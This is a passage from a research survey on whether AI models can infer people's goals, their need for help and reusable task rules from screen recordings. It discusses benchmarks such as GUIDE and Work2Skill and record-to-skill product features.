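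This is similar to the create and resume operations in PIRF, but after the recording ends, the system also goes through all the tasks again and merges those that turn out to have the same objective. A live assistant would have to do without that correction or make it late.

Jiang and colleagues scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how closely the system's grouping matches the reference on whether each pair of activities belongs to the same task. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. The system averaged 0.974, and its score fell slightly as tasks were split into more pieces, from 0.980 with two pieces per task to 0.968 with four. Its count of tasks was off by about 0.5 on average.

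This is much better evidence that a model can separate tasks by their content than the Act2Intention scores are. The sessions were still tidier than a real day at a computer. Each piece contained at least ten activities, and one activity can include several actions, while detours to another task in the original recordings lasted a median of only five actions. The pieces in a mixed session may also have come from different people's computers, whose files and accounts would give the system extra clues.

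The system did less well with activity that belonged to no task. It has no equivalent of the idle operation, so it must assign everything the user does to some task. The researchers checked 1,000 of its decisions about where one task ended and another began. In 6.8% of them, the system turned part of a task into a separate task, and about a third of these cases involved people who had switched to personal browsing. In another 2.5%, it treated the operations of the recording software as a task. In 2.4%, it confused tasks that shared a workspace, such as two analyses in the same notebook.

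A correct grouping also doesn't guarantee a correct statement of the goal. On the 38 original recordings, the system's list of tasks captured the assigned task in 36 cases according to one model judge and 34 according to a second. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the mixed sessions, so it isn't known how well the system would name 15 interleaved goals.

Tutorial videos are an easier case of the same problem. *CUA-Master* (2026), a November project that collects training tasks for computer-use agents, uses a model to divide each video into tasks and write a goal for each one. The model also discards introductions, advertisements and stretches where the presenter only talks. It can use a timestamped transcript, in which the presenter often announces the next task. A recording of someone working alone has no such announcements, and idle browsing can look the same on screen as the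 start of a purposeful search.

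## Can models read intent and the need for help in open-ended work?

In open-ended work, models can often recognise what someone is doing at a given moment, but they are poor at noticing when the person needs help. The main evidence is *GUIDE*, the March 2026 benchmark built on recordings of novices using creative and office software. The best model tested picked the user's immediate goal from four options 71% of the time, but seven of the eight models missed more than 60% of the moments when someone needed help.

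People designing a slide or editing a photo often start with a rough idea and work out the rest by trying things, whereas someone booking a table usually knows what they want before they open the app. In one recording, a novice designed a sign-up screen in Canva. Seven minutes in, they wanted a progress bar but weren't sure what it was for, and asked ChatGPT for help. At 21 minutes they came across something they liked "so much better" and kept it. A goal written near the start might not have described what this person wanted by the end.

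The evidence on the screen is also harder to interpret. A user who moves an element several times and then puts it back may have wasted effort, or may have been finding out which position they preferred. Repeated use of "undo" can mean confusion or careful refinement. Checking whether the recording fulfils the goal doesn't help much, because almost any finished poster fulfils "Design a movie poster".

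### What the benchmark tests

The researchers recorded 54 novices using ten programs: Photoshop, GIMP, Figma, Canva, PowerPoint, Google Slides, Premiere Pro, CapCut, Excel and Google Sheets. The 120 sessions averaged 34 minutes and totaled 67.5 hours. Each task had a few requirements but no correct result, and three people did each one. The novices thought aloud as they worked. The researchers used these spoken thoughts to label the recordings but withheld them from the models, which received 32 silent frames from each clip.

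In the first test, the model has to say which of nine behaviour states the user is in.

| Phase | State | What the user is doing | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Task understanding and preparation | Reading instructions, gathering files | 9% |
| Planning | Ideation and planning | Outlining or sketching the result | 8% |
| Execution | Exploration and decision-making | Trying options to compare them | 15% |
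| Execution | Performing actions | Working with purpose and little hesitation | 30% |
| Problem-solving | Frustration | Stuck, confused or annoyed | 9% |
| Problem-solving | Debugging | Investigating the cause of a problem | 7% |
| Problem-solving | Seeking external help | Turning to a search engine, tutorial or chatbot | 5% |
| Evaluation | Waiting and monitoring | Waiting for the software to finish | 2% |
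| Evaluation | Assessment | Reviewing the work so far | 15% |

The test has 200 clips of each state, so random guessing would score 11%. The clips average 14 seconds. In the second test, the model picks the user's immediate goal from four options after a clip of about 25 seconds. In the third, the model decides whether the user needs help and, for users who do, picks the right kind of help from four options.

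The goals in the second test are small. For one Excel clip, the options were to change the start date, end date or date interval of a chart's horizontal axis, or to reverse its vertical axis. The prompt also names the program and the overall task, such as designing a Gantt chart, so the test doesn't require models to infer what the whole session is for, which is a harder part of open-ended work.

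### Goals are easier to recognise than difficulty

| Model | State | Immediate goal | Help needed? | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (for "Help needed?", always yes) | 11% | 25% | 66% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 71% | 39% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42% | 68% | 70% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 65% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38% | 63% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 61% | 50% | 46% |
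| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 61% | 46% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 23% | 46% | 35% | 27% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 22% | 44% | 34% | 24% |

Every model did much better than chance at picking the goal, and Claude still scored 65% under the stricter scoring. But when judging whether the user needed help, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than always answering yes, and only by four percentage points. On F1, even Gemini did slightly worse, scoring 0.77 against about 0.79 for always answering yes.

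Claude detected a need for help in only 9% of the clips where the user needed it, but judging by its published precision, it raised a false alarm in only about 2% of the other clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 78% of the cases where the user needed help, but raised a false alarm in about 46% of the clips where the user didn't.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where people probably need help much less often. The 66% reflects how the researchers assembled the test. Frustration and debugging together make up 16% of the labels across all the recordings. If people needed help 16% of the time and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, only about one in four of its offers would go to someone who needed help.

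### Why frustration looks like progress

The models recognised frustration in only 7% of the clips that showed it and debugging in 4%, which is worse than random guessing. They mistook frustration for purposeful action 39% of the time and for exploration 31%. They were far better at recognising when users were seeking outside help (61%), which often brings a search page or a chatbot onto the screen.

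The researchers think that models interpret repeated clicking and rapid mouse movements as deliberate progress. That is plausible, but some of the frustration may not have been visible. The definition of frustration includes sighing and complaining, and the labels drew on what people said. In one CapCut clip, the user paused and said, "That's very strange, honestly." Without the sound, the user could just as well have been thinking. The researchers don't report how well people do with the silent clips, so it isn't clear how many of these cases anyone could have recognised.

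Some signs of difficulty may lie in mouse movements that still frames don't capture well. In *The Frustrometer* (2026), 14 people did increasingly difficult tasks with interactive charts while sensors recorded them. Observers marked when each person was stuck, and the researchers trained classifiers to reproduce those judgements. The classifiers were roughly 70% accurate with the best combination of sensors and only slightly less accurate with mouse movement alone. The models in *GUIDE* received about two frames per second for the behaviour test, which would lose much of the mouse's path.

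### What if the model knows the state and the goal?

The researchers repeated the help tests twice, first telling the models the user's state and then also telling them the user's immediate goal.

| Test | Model | Video only | With the state | With the state and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help needed? | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 59% | 59% |
| Help needed? | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| Help needed? | GPT-4o | 50% | 88% | 88% |
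| Kind of help | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 62% | 83% |
| Kind of help | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 57% | 80% |
| Kind of help | GPT-4o | 46% | 48% | 80% |
| Kind of help | InternVideo2.5-8B | 24% | 29% | 74% |

The larger models were better at judging whether the user needed help when they were given the state, and what kind of help when they were given the goal. The state made little difference to picking the goal, with Claude's accuracy rising only from 71% to 73%.

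The researchers conclude that assistants need a structured understanding of the user. However, much of GPT-4o's improvement could have come from reading the added labels, which may have nearly given away the answers. The label "frustration" appears 415 times on clips where the user needed help and once on a clip where the user didn't. By the published counts, a program that ignored the video and answered yes whenever the label was frustration, debugging or seeking external help would be right at least 76% of the time.

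The overlap is unsurprising because the labels for both came from the same spoken thoughts. A remark such as "I can't find Layer Mask" suggests both frustration and a need for help. If the goal is to insert some text, "find the tool to add text" is the obvious kind of help. InternVideo2.5-8B did no better than chance from the video alone, so its jump to 74% probably came mostly from matching the goal to the options. A test with the labels but no video would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't report one. If the goal accounts for most of the improvement, an assistant might gain more by asking what the user is trying to do than by watching more closely.

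### How far can the labels be trusted?

Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the labels for all three tests and wrote the incorrect answer options. Two people who had passed a quiz on the definitions checked each behaviour-state label, with 96.1% agreement. But they could see Gemini's label and reasoning, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the clips from scratch. For the help tests, the researchers checked the items themselves and kept 79%.

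Any advantage this gave Gemini most likely affected the question of whether the user needed help, where it led by 16 points. Some of that lead could reflect Gemini's own criteria for when a user needs help.

The help test also largely leaves out people who were unsure but managing, and they may be the hardest for an assistant to judge. The researchers compared clips in which users explicitly asked for help or searched for it with clips in which users were clearly confident. They shortened some clips to remove visible clues, such as a switch to Google. Claude's 71% came from choosing among four options, so it probably overstates how often Claude could name the goal unaided. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

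*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the moments when people turned to an AI model as evidence that they wanted help, which avoids having to judge how they felt. The data cover more than 500 hours of ordinary computer use, mostly by students, and about a quarter of the 28,528 recorded events involved such a model. This evidence comes from real behaviour, but it partly reflects a habit of using chatbots, and it misses people who struggle on alone. Tang and colleagues also found that the screenshots most relevant to a request were often not the latest ones, so a 25-second clip may leave out what led to the problem.

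### Advice after the task is finished

An assistant can avoid interrupting by waiting until the user has finished. *The Invisible Mentor* (Yan, Head and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for Excel. It takes a frame from the screen recording every five seconds, and GPT-4.1 lists the user's actions and the contents of the spreadsheet. A second, text-only stage groups the actions into workflows, looks for inefficient ones and recommends up to three improvements with exact instructions.

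For example, one user ran Find and Replace to change "W" to "Woman" in a column of inconsistent entries. This garbled some of the longer entries, so the user had to run a second replacement to repair them. The system described both steps and suggested a single formula that would have standardised the whole column.

The researchers chose the five-second interval after a pilot test. With a frame every second, the model reported the same action several times, and with one every ten seconds, it missed brief events such as pop-up messages. They then tested the system on 25 recordings of people doing simple operations in small workbooks. Its F1 for identifying these operations was about 90%, but it missed bold text in 58% of the sessions where someone had applied it, changes of font colour in 36% and resized columns in 19%. Some of these actions happened between frames, and others barely changed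 the picture.

That F1 score measures how well the system identifies the user's actions, not their goals. Missing a change to bold text may not affect advice about formulas, but Yan, Head and colleagues warn that recognition errors can lead the system to describe things the user never did.

In the user study, 20 people answered four questions about sales data from a clothing shop or a pizza business. Most were experienced, and 15 used spreadsheets every day. Each person then reviewed three suggestions from the Invisible Mentor and three from Excel Copilot, Microsoft's built-in assistant. The researchers gave the tools neutral names and varied their order. Copilot had access to the workbook, but participants had to describe their recent steps to it in a prompt.

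Participants rated the Invisible Mentor's suggestions higher on all eight questions, including those on usefulness, clarity, relevance and learning. They also found that it took less effort to use, and most preferred it overall. Their confidence about privacy didn't differ significantly between the tools, even though one relied on a recording of their screen.

This is good evidence that people like advice based on what they did. It is weaker evidence that the system understood the video well, because participants may also have liked not having to write a prompt and getting suggestions in a clear, purpose-built format. The researchers didn't test whether anyone worked faster afterwards. They gave examples of inefficient workflows the system had found, but didn't have independent experts count how often it criticised a reasonable one.

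The questions were fixed, so the system could usually treat fewer steps as better. That can be wrong in open-ended work, where someone who tries four kinds of chart may be deciding which one they like. For data dashboards, the researchers suggest pointing out alternatives or missed comparisons instead of inefficiencies. A few participants also said they would have liked suggestions while they were still working instead of at the end.

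### Help while the work is under way

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, studied help during open-ended work. They first had a hidden researcher play the part of the AI while 14 people explored a dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States, with no set questions to answer. The researcher watched their screens, listened to them think aloud and sent help when it seemed useful. Participants used the help in 38 of 70 cases. Even a person with far more evidence than a silent clip provides often misjudged what help to offer or when to offer it.

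The researchers then built SpotMe, a browser assistant that runs on GPT-5.4. Every 15 seconds, the model receives ten screenshots from the previous 30 seconds, a record of clicks and typing, and a transcript of what the user said. It either stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly. For example, if the user says that 70% of incidents involved Black people while the chart shows 35%, it is meant to correct the figure immediately, which requires little guesswork about the user's goal.

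Sixteen people tried SpotMe. On a seven-point scale, 15 gave at least 5 for how well the help fitted what they were trying to do, and 13 gave at least 5 for its timing. These ratings are encouraging, but the study didn't compare SpotMe with another assistant, and participants used it in a single guided session. SpotMe could also hear participants think aloud, so the results don't show how well it would do from the screen alone.

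Participants' comments were more mixed than their ratings. One felt pressure when the system responded while they were still forming a thought, and another called it "a step ahead of me". A third wanted it to think further ahead. The researchers also showed participants the evidence the system had used for each decision. Five still couldn't tell how that evidence led to its conclusions about them, with one asking, "How would it know I'm confused?"

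In open-ended work, a suggestion can also change the goal. One participant worried that being pointed towards a particular state's data could create "a certain agenda". If a user follows a suggestion, the assistant may have inferred the goal correctly, or it may have given the user a new one. The experts in the Lumière study had the same problem when they gave bad advice and users began trying the features it mentioned. Being watched also changed people's behaviour, and one participant highlighted text because they knew the system looked for it.

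### Too quiet or too eager?

Most models in *GUIDE* were too slow to recognize when users needed help, whereas models given long recordings with idle browsing offered unneeded help. The difference probably depends on what the researchers asked and how they chose the examples, so neither result shows a fixed tendency in the models.

Other recent tests also found both missed needs and excessive help. In *Deep Personalization*, three models small enough to run on a personal computer detected only 8% to 19% of the moments when a simulated user wanted help, before they had adapted to that user. By contrast, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were often too eager to help. Its test used emails, calendar entries and other records instead of screen recordings, and 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave an acceptable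 response 73% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 70% of the time. Of the rejected responses, 61% came too early or went too far. The two best models also intervened least often.

The right balance also depends on the person. After trying SpotMe, seven participants wanted it to be able to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent unless asked. The other three said it would depend on the situation.

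The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* learns such preferences from experience. In one researcher's own week of use, it first learned that a visible "TODO" was a chance to help. By the fifth day, it helped when the researcher was filling one in but stayed silent when they were only scrolling through the document. In the week-long study with ten people, six received no suggestion they found helpful on the first day, but all six did later. But the study counted a missed need only when someone asked the assistant for help, so its improving scores don't show whether the assistant got better at noticing people who needed help but didn't ask for it.

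## Can an agent repeat a task it has only watched?

An agent can often repeat a task after watching a person do it once, but in most products and tests someone also explains the goal in words. The recording alone is rarely enough, because besides describing the task correctly, the agent has to separate the rule the person follows every time from the details of that one occasion.

### The rule and the details

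Suppose that on 2 June a user records themselves opening a folder, attaching "May report.pdf" to an email to Ana and sending it. "Send the May report to Ana" correctly describes the goal, but an agent that followed that description in July would send Ana the same report again.

The recording doesn't show how to choose the month, the file and the recipient next time. The month probably changes, since few people send the same monthly report twice. The user may have picked the file because its name included the previous month, because it was the newest in the folder or because it was the only PDF. Ana may always get the report, or she may have got it this time because she was running that month's budget meeting or had asked for it.

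All of these explanations fit every click. They lead to different actions only later, when someone saves a newer file in the folder or a different person runs the meeting. This problem remains even when a single trajectory makes the user's goal clear, as it did on 2 June. The recording also covers only what happened that day, so it doesn't show whether the user would have waited, sent a draft or warned Ana if the report had been late.

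An agent can guess that the month changes from general knowledge about monthly reports. That knowledge doesn't help with the recipient, which depends on how the particular office works. The agent can get the information it needs in several ways.

| New information | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| While recording, the user says, "I send last month's report to whoever is running the budget meeting" | The month, the file and the recipient | Anything the user didn't mention, such as what to do if the report is late |
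| In a July recording, the user sends the June report to Ana | The month changes | Whether Ana always gets the report or just ran both meetings |
| In a July recording, the user sends the June report to Ben | The month and the recipient change | How the user chooses the recipient |
| The agent asks, "Should this always go to Ana?" | The recipient, if the user explains a "no" | Details the agent didn't ask about |

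Narration can clear up the most details at once because the user can explain their reasons, which further recordings don't supply. Answering a question takes the user only a few seconds, but the agent has to recognise that a detail is in doubt before it can ask. It makes sense to ask first about details where a mistake could do real harm, such as who should receive confidential figures, and later about those where it would only be a nuisance, such as which month's report to send.

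### Products that learn from a recording

Older macro recorders avoid the problem by treating every detail as fixed. They repeat the same clicks and keystrokes, so they would attach the May report every month. Researchers have studied how to generalise from a user's example for decades, under the name "programming by demonstration". In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released features that turn a recording into a skill, which is a set of reusable written instructions that an agent follows to repeat a kind of task. *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026) describes OpenAI's feature as part of the programming-by-demonstration tradition.

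OpenAI's Record & Replay came to the Mac version of its Codex app on 18 June, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* describes it in ChatGPT Work as well. OpenAI's guide, *Record & Replay*, suggests using the feature for tasks such as filing an expense or downloading a regular report. Codex observes the user's actions and window contents until the user stops the recording. It then drafts a skill that lists when to use the workflow, the inputs, the steps and how to check the result.

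OpenAI expects the user to supply much of what the recording doesn't show. Before recording, the user should state the goal and say which inputs might vary. Afterwards, they should add details the recording didn't show, such as naming conventions and the reasons for decisions. Each time they use the skill, they provide any values that have changed. OpenAI recommends the feature for workflows with stable steps and a clear test of success.

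Anthropic's feature followed in July. Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported on 21 July that it was rolling out in Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list an earlier version for the Chrome browser, "Record a workflow", under December 2025.

According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the app records the screen, clicks and typing, as well as speech unless the user mutes the microphone. The company advises users to talk as they work, because Claude can't tell from the screen why they skipped a step or how they chose between two options. A recording can last about ten minutes. The feature works only on Macs and isn't available on the Free or Enterprise plans.

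Claude then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving. If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead. A July recording of the report task could therefore correct a skill based on the June one. Anthropic doesn't keep the video or audio, but a set of screenshots stays in the task until the user deletes it. Both companies warn users not to show passwords or other sensitive information.

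Both products largely leave it to the user to find mistakes in the draft. Some mistakes are hard to spot because the draft correctly describes what the user did that day. For example, a user may approve "Attach the newest file and email it to Ana" because that is exactly what they did. Mistakes can also spread between tools because, according to Vaughan, the same skill file works in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and many others.

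Neither company's guide gives a success rate, so the best evidence on how well this works comes from research projects.

### Work2Skill

The largest set of results is in *Work2Skill* (2026), published in October by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions. They collected 350 recordings of people completing desktop tasks. Of these, 286 show tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of OSWorld. The other 64 show tasks of limited scope (the "Bounded Action" group) from MyPCBench, a benchmark of office work and everyday errands. The recordings average 80 seconds on OSWorld-Verified and 119 seconds on MyPCBench, with more than 30 actions each. The researchers discarded any that were incomplete or ended in the wrong state.

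Each recording combines video with mouse and keyboard events and, where available, the names of the controls the person used. A model reads the task instruction, then decides which logs, still images and stretches of video to inspect. It drafts a skill, goes back to the recording if something is unclear, and revises the draft. For one restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 looked at 22 still images and sampled the two-and-a-half-minute video twice.

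The researchers' writing rules address the difference between a rule and a detail. When names, dates and other values in the recording are inputs, the model must replace them with descriptions of what the task requires. It must keep formulas, thresholds, quantities, the order of steps and the reasons for choosing one item over another. If the recording leaves something unclear, the skill should include a check the agent can make on the screen, or state the limitation. The model also mustn't assume that every change in the recording is part of the task. If the user in the report example had deleted an old draft along the way, the skill shouldn't include a step for deleting drafts.

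Four models wrote skills and then attempted the same tasks with the skills added to their prompts. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

| Model | MyPCBench, no skill | MyPCBench, with skill | Gain | OSWorld-Verified, no skill | OSWorld-Verified, with skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.73 | 85.27 | 10.54 | 74.47 | 81.97 | 7.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.53 | 86.20 | 4.67 | 79.23 | 82.34 | 3.11 |
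| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.38 | 44.56 | 6.18 | 32.52 | 36.36 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.27 | 34.11 | 9.84 | 27.48 | 33.41 | 5.93 |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the gains are small. Opus fully completed 227 of the 286 OSWorld-Verified tasks with skills and 223 without them. GPT-5.5 improved more on MyPCBench, from 15 to 31 of the 64 tasks.

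The form of the guidance mattered too. On MyPCBench, the skills raised the four models' scores by an average of 7.8 points. A plain list of the demonstrated actions, taken from a system called ShowUI-Aloha, raised them by an average of only 0.5 points, and the text of a tutorial from another system, Demo2Tutorial, by only 1.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems because the researchers used only part of their output, without images.

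### Did the skills capture the rule?

To test whether the skills worked on other occasions, the researchers wrote a variant of each MyPCBench task. In one, a Friday evening flight to New York with a seat on the left became a Tuesday morning flight to Philadelphia with a seat on the right. The models scored 3.9 to 8.6 points higher with their original skills than with no skill. The average gain was 7.3 points, almost as large as on the original tasks.

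This is good evidence that the skills weren't just records of one occasion. But the agent also received a new instruction with the new destination, day and seat, and its prompt told it not to rely on values from the recording. In the report example, this is like telling the agent to send the June report to Ben. The skill has to allow a different recipient, but the agent doesn't have to work out from the recording that the recipient changes.

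The model that wrote the skill also had the original instruction. *Work2Skill* therefore tests whether a model can learn a procedure more than whether it can infer a goal. The instruction can also help the model separate inputs from fixed steps, because anything the user asks for by name is probably an input.

In the restaurant booking task, the user asks for a table for ten at the restaurant Cotogna. Before confirming, the agent has to look at three other restaurants in the Scranton area as a fallback and save the top two as favourites. With guidance from either of the other systems, GPT-5.5 booked the table but didn't complete the fallback steps, and scored 55. With the skill, it scored 100. The instruction already included all the fallback steps, so the skill probably helped partly as a checklist.

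A checklist written from the instruction alone might then have worked as well. The researchers didn't test that, but they did test skills written without parts of the recording. Without the still images, GPT-5.5's score fell to 74.64, about the same as with no skill, even though the model that wrote the skill still had the instruction, the action log and the video. This suggests that the gain depended on what was on the screen. But the video showed the same screens as the stills, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

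The booking skill also includes some guesses about which details are fixed. It treats the restaurant, date and party size as inputs, but it always looks for fallbacks in the Scranton area, which is wrong if the user wants a table while away from home. It also keeps the app's default time if the user doesn't give one. Both guesses are reasonable from a single demonstration, but only the user could confirm them.

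### OmegaUse-SOP

*OmegaUse-SOP* (short for "standard operating procedure"; Xiao, An and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system from Baidu and a Chinese power engineering company. The system turns an expert's clicks into instructions for professional software, but a person decides what changes.

The system saves a screenshot just before each click or key press to capture the screen the expert was looking at. For a click, it finds the button, icon or menu item at that position and crops it out. A model then takes the full screenshot, the marked area and, if available, the screen after the click, and writes an instruction that describes the item and where to find it, so that an agent can locate it even if it has moved.

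For typing, the system already knows which keys the expert pressed, so the model has to explain what the text was for. Instead of "enter the recorded text", it might write "type the project name into the project-name field". That identifies the text as a project name but doesn't establish whether the next project will have the same name, so the user marks the values that should change. The user also adds any rules that the recording didn't show, such as clearing a field before typing in it.

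As the agent carries out the task, it receives information for one step at a time. After each step, a model compares the screen with the one from the demonstration, ignoring harmless differences such as the time. If the screens differ in a way that matters, the user can continue, retry or stop.

Xiao and colleagues tested the system on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power systems. The tasks included importing weather data, setting the angle of the panels and running a simulation. Experts judged whether each attempt succeeded.

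| Model | Tasks completed from the instruction alone | Tasks completed with OmegaUse-SOP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A task counted as completed if any one of three attempts succeeded, so an agent that succeeded in only half its attempts would have about an even chance of getting 5 out of 5. The improvement is still large, particularly for Qwen, but it doesn't show that the agents are reliable enough to work unsupervised.

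Turning clicks into written instructions seems to have been important. When Qwen received the raw record of the demonstration instead, it completed only two tasks, one more than with no demonstration. It's less clear how much of the remaining improvement came from the recording and how much from the experts' added rules, some of which they wrote after seeing the agent fail.

Under one of those rules, values given by the user take priority, with a panel tilt of 35 degrees as an example. An expert added the rule because, during trials, a model sometimes kept a value from the demonstration or an earlier input even when the user had given a new one. In *Work2Skill*, though, the skills still helped when the values changed.

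### What does success reveal about understanding?

An agent that completes a task after watching a recording may not have learned anything from the recording. Opus 4.8 completed 78% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks without being given a skill. Only improvement over that baseline can be evidence of what the recording contributed, and Opus improved by just over one percentage point.

An agent can also succeed while misunderstanding the goal. Suppose the user's rule is to send last month's report, but the agent's skill for the task is to send the newest file in the folder. The agent will send the right file every month until someone saves another file there after the report. A test can't detect this error if it repeats the original task or changes it only in ways that leave both rules selecting the same file. If the request names the file and the recipient, an agent can succeed without knowing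 the rule at all.

An agent can also understand a task it has watched but fail to repeat it. The newsletter test in The Rundown AI's *Automate Tasks With Claude’s “Record a Skill” Feature* involved uploading a large video to YouTube through Safari. Claude learned the steps, but the saved skill couldn't complete the upload because Safari didn't support the browser actions it needed and the alternative through Chrome couldn't handle such a large file. The attempt would count as a failure in a success rate, even though Claude had understood the task.

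Failures in the PVsyst trials also had different causes. When a model had to change the number of solar modules, it sometimes clicked the arrow that moved the number the wrong way, which is a mistake in operating the software. Keeping an old panel tilt is a different kind of mistake, because the agent carries over a detail from another occasion. Both lead to a wrong setting, so someone has to look at the agent's steps to tell them apart.

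To separate understanding from execution, *Work2Skill* had one model write the skill and another carry it out on the original MyPCBench tasks.

| Model that wrote the skill | Score when GPT-5.5 did the task | Score when Qwen3.5-9B did the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.73 | 24.27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.81 | 34.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.27 | 36.66 |

The middle column shows how much the skills contributed. GPT-5.5 scored 9.5 points higher with its own skills than with Qwen's, although both sets came from the same recordings. GPT-5.5 either understood the recordings better than Qwen or wrote clearer instructions. In the last column, Qwen scored only 36.66 with the same GPT-5.5 skills, mainly because it had trouble operating the software. That score alone could make the skills look poor.

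A more direct test would have the agent state the rule before acting, with the statement and the result scored separately. The person in the recording would also have to state their rule, for comparison with the agent's. The agent would get only a short request, such as "Send this month's report", on several occasions when the plausible rules led to different actions. In one month, the folder would contain a newer file, and in another, someone other than Ana would run the meeting. An agent that asked who should get the report should also pass, since that can't be determined from the recording.
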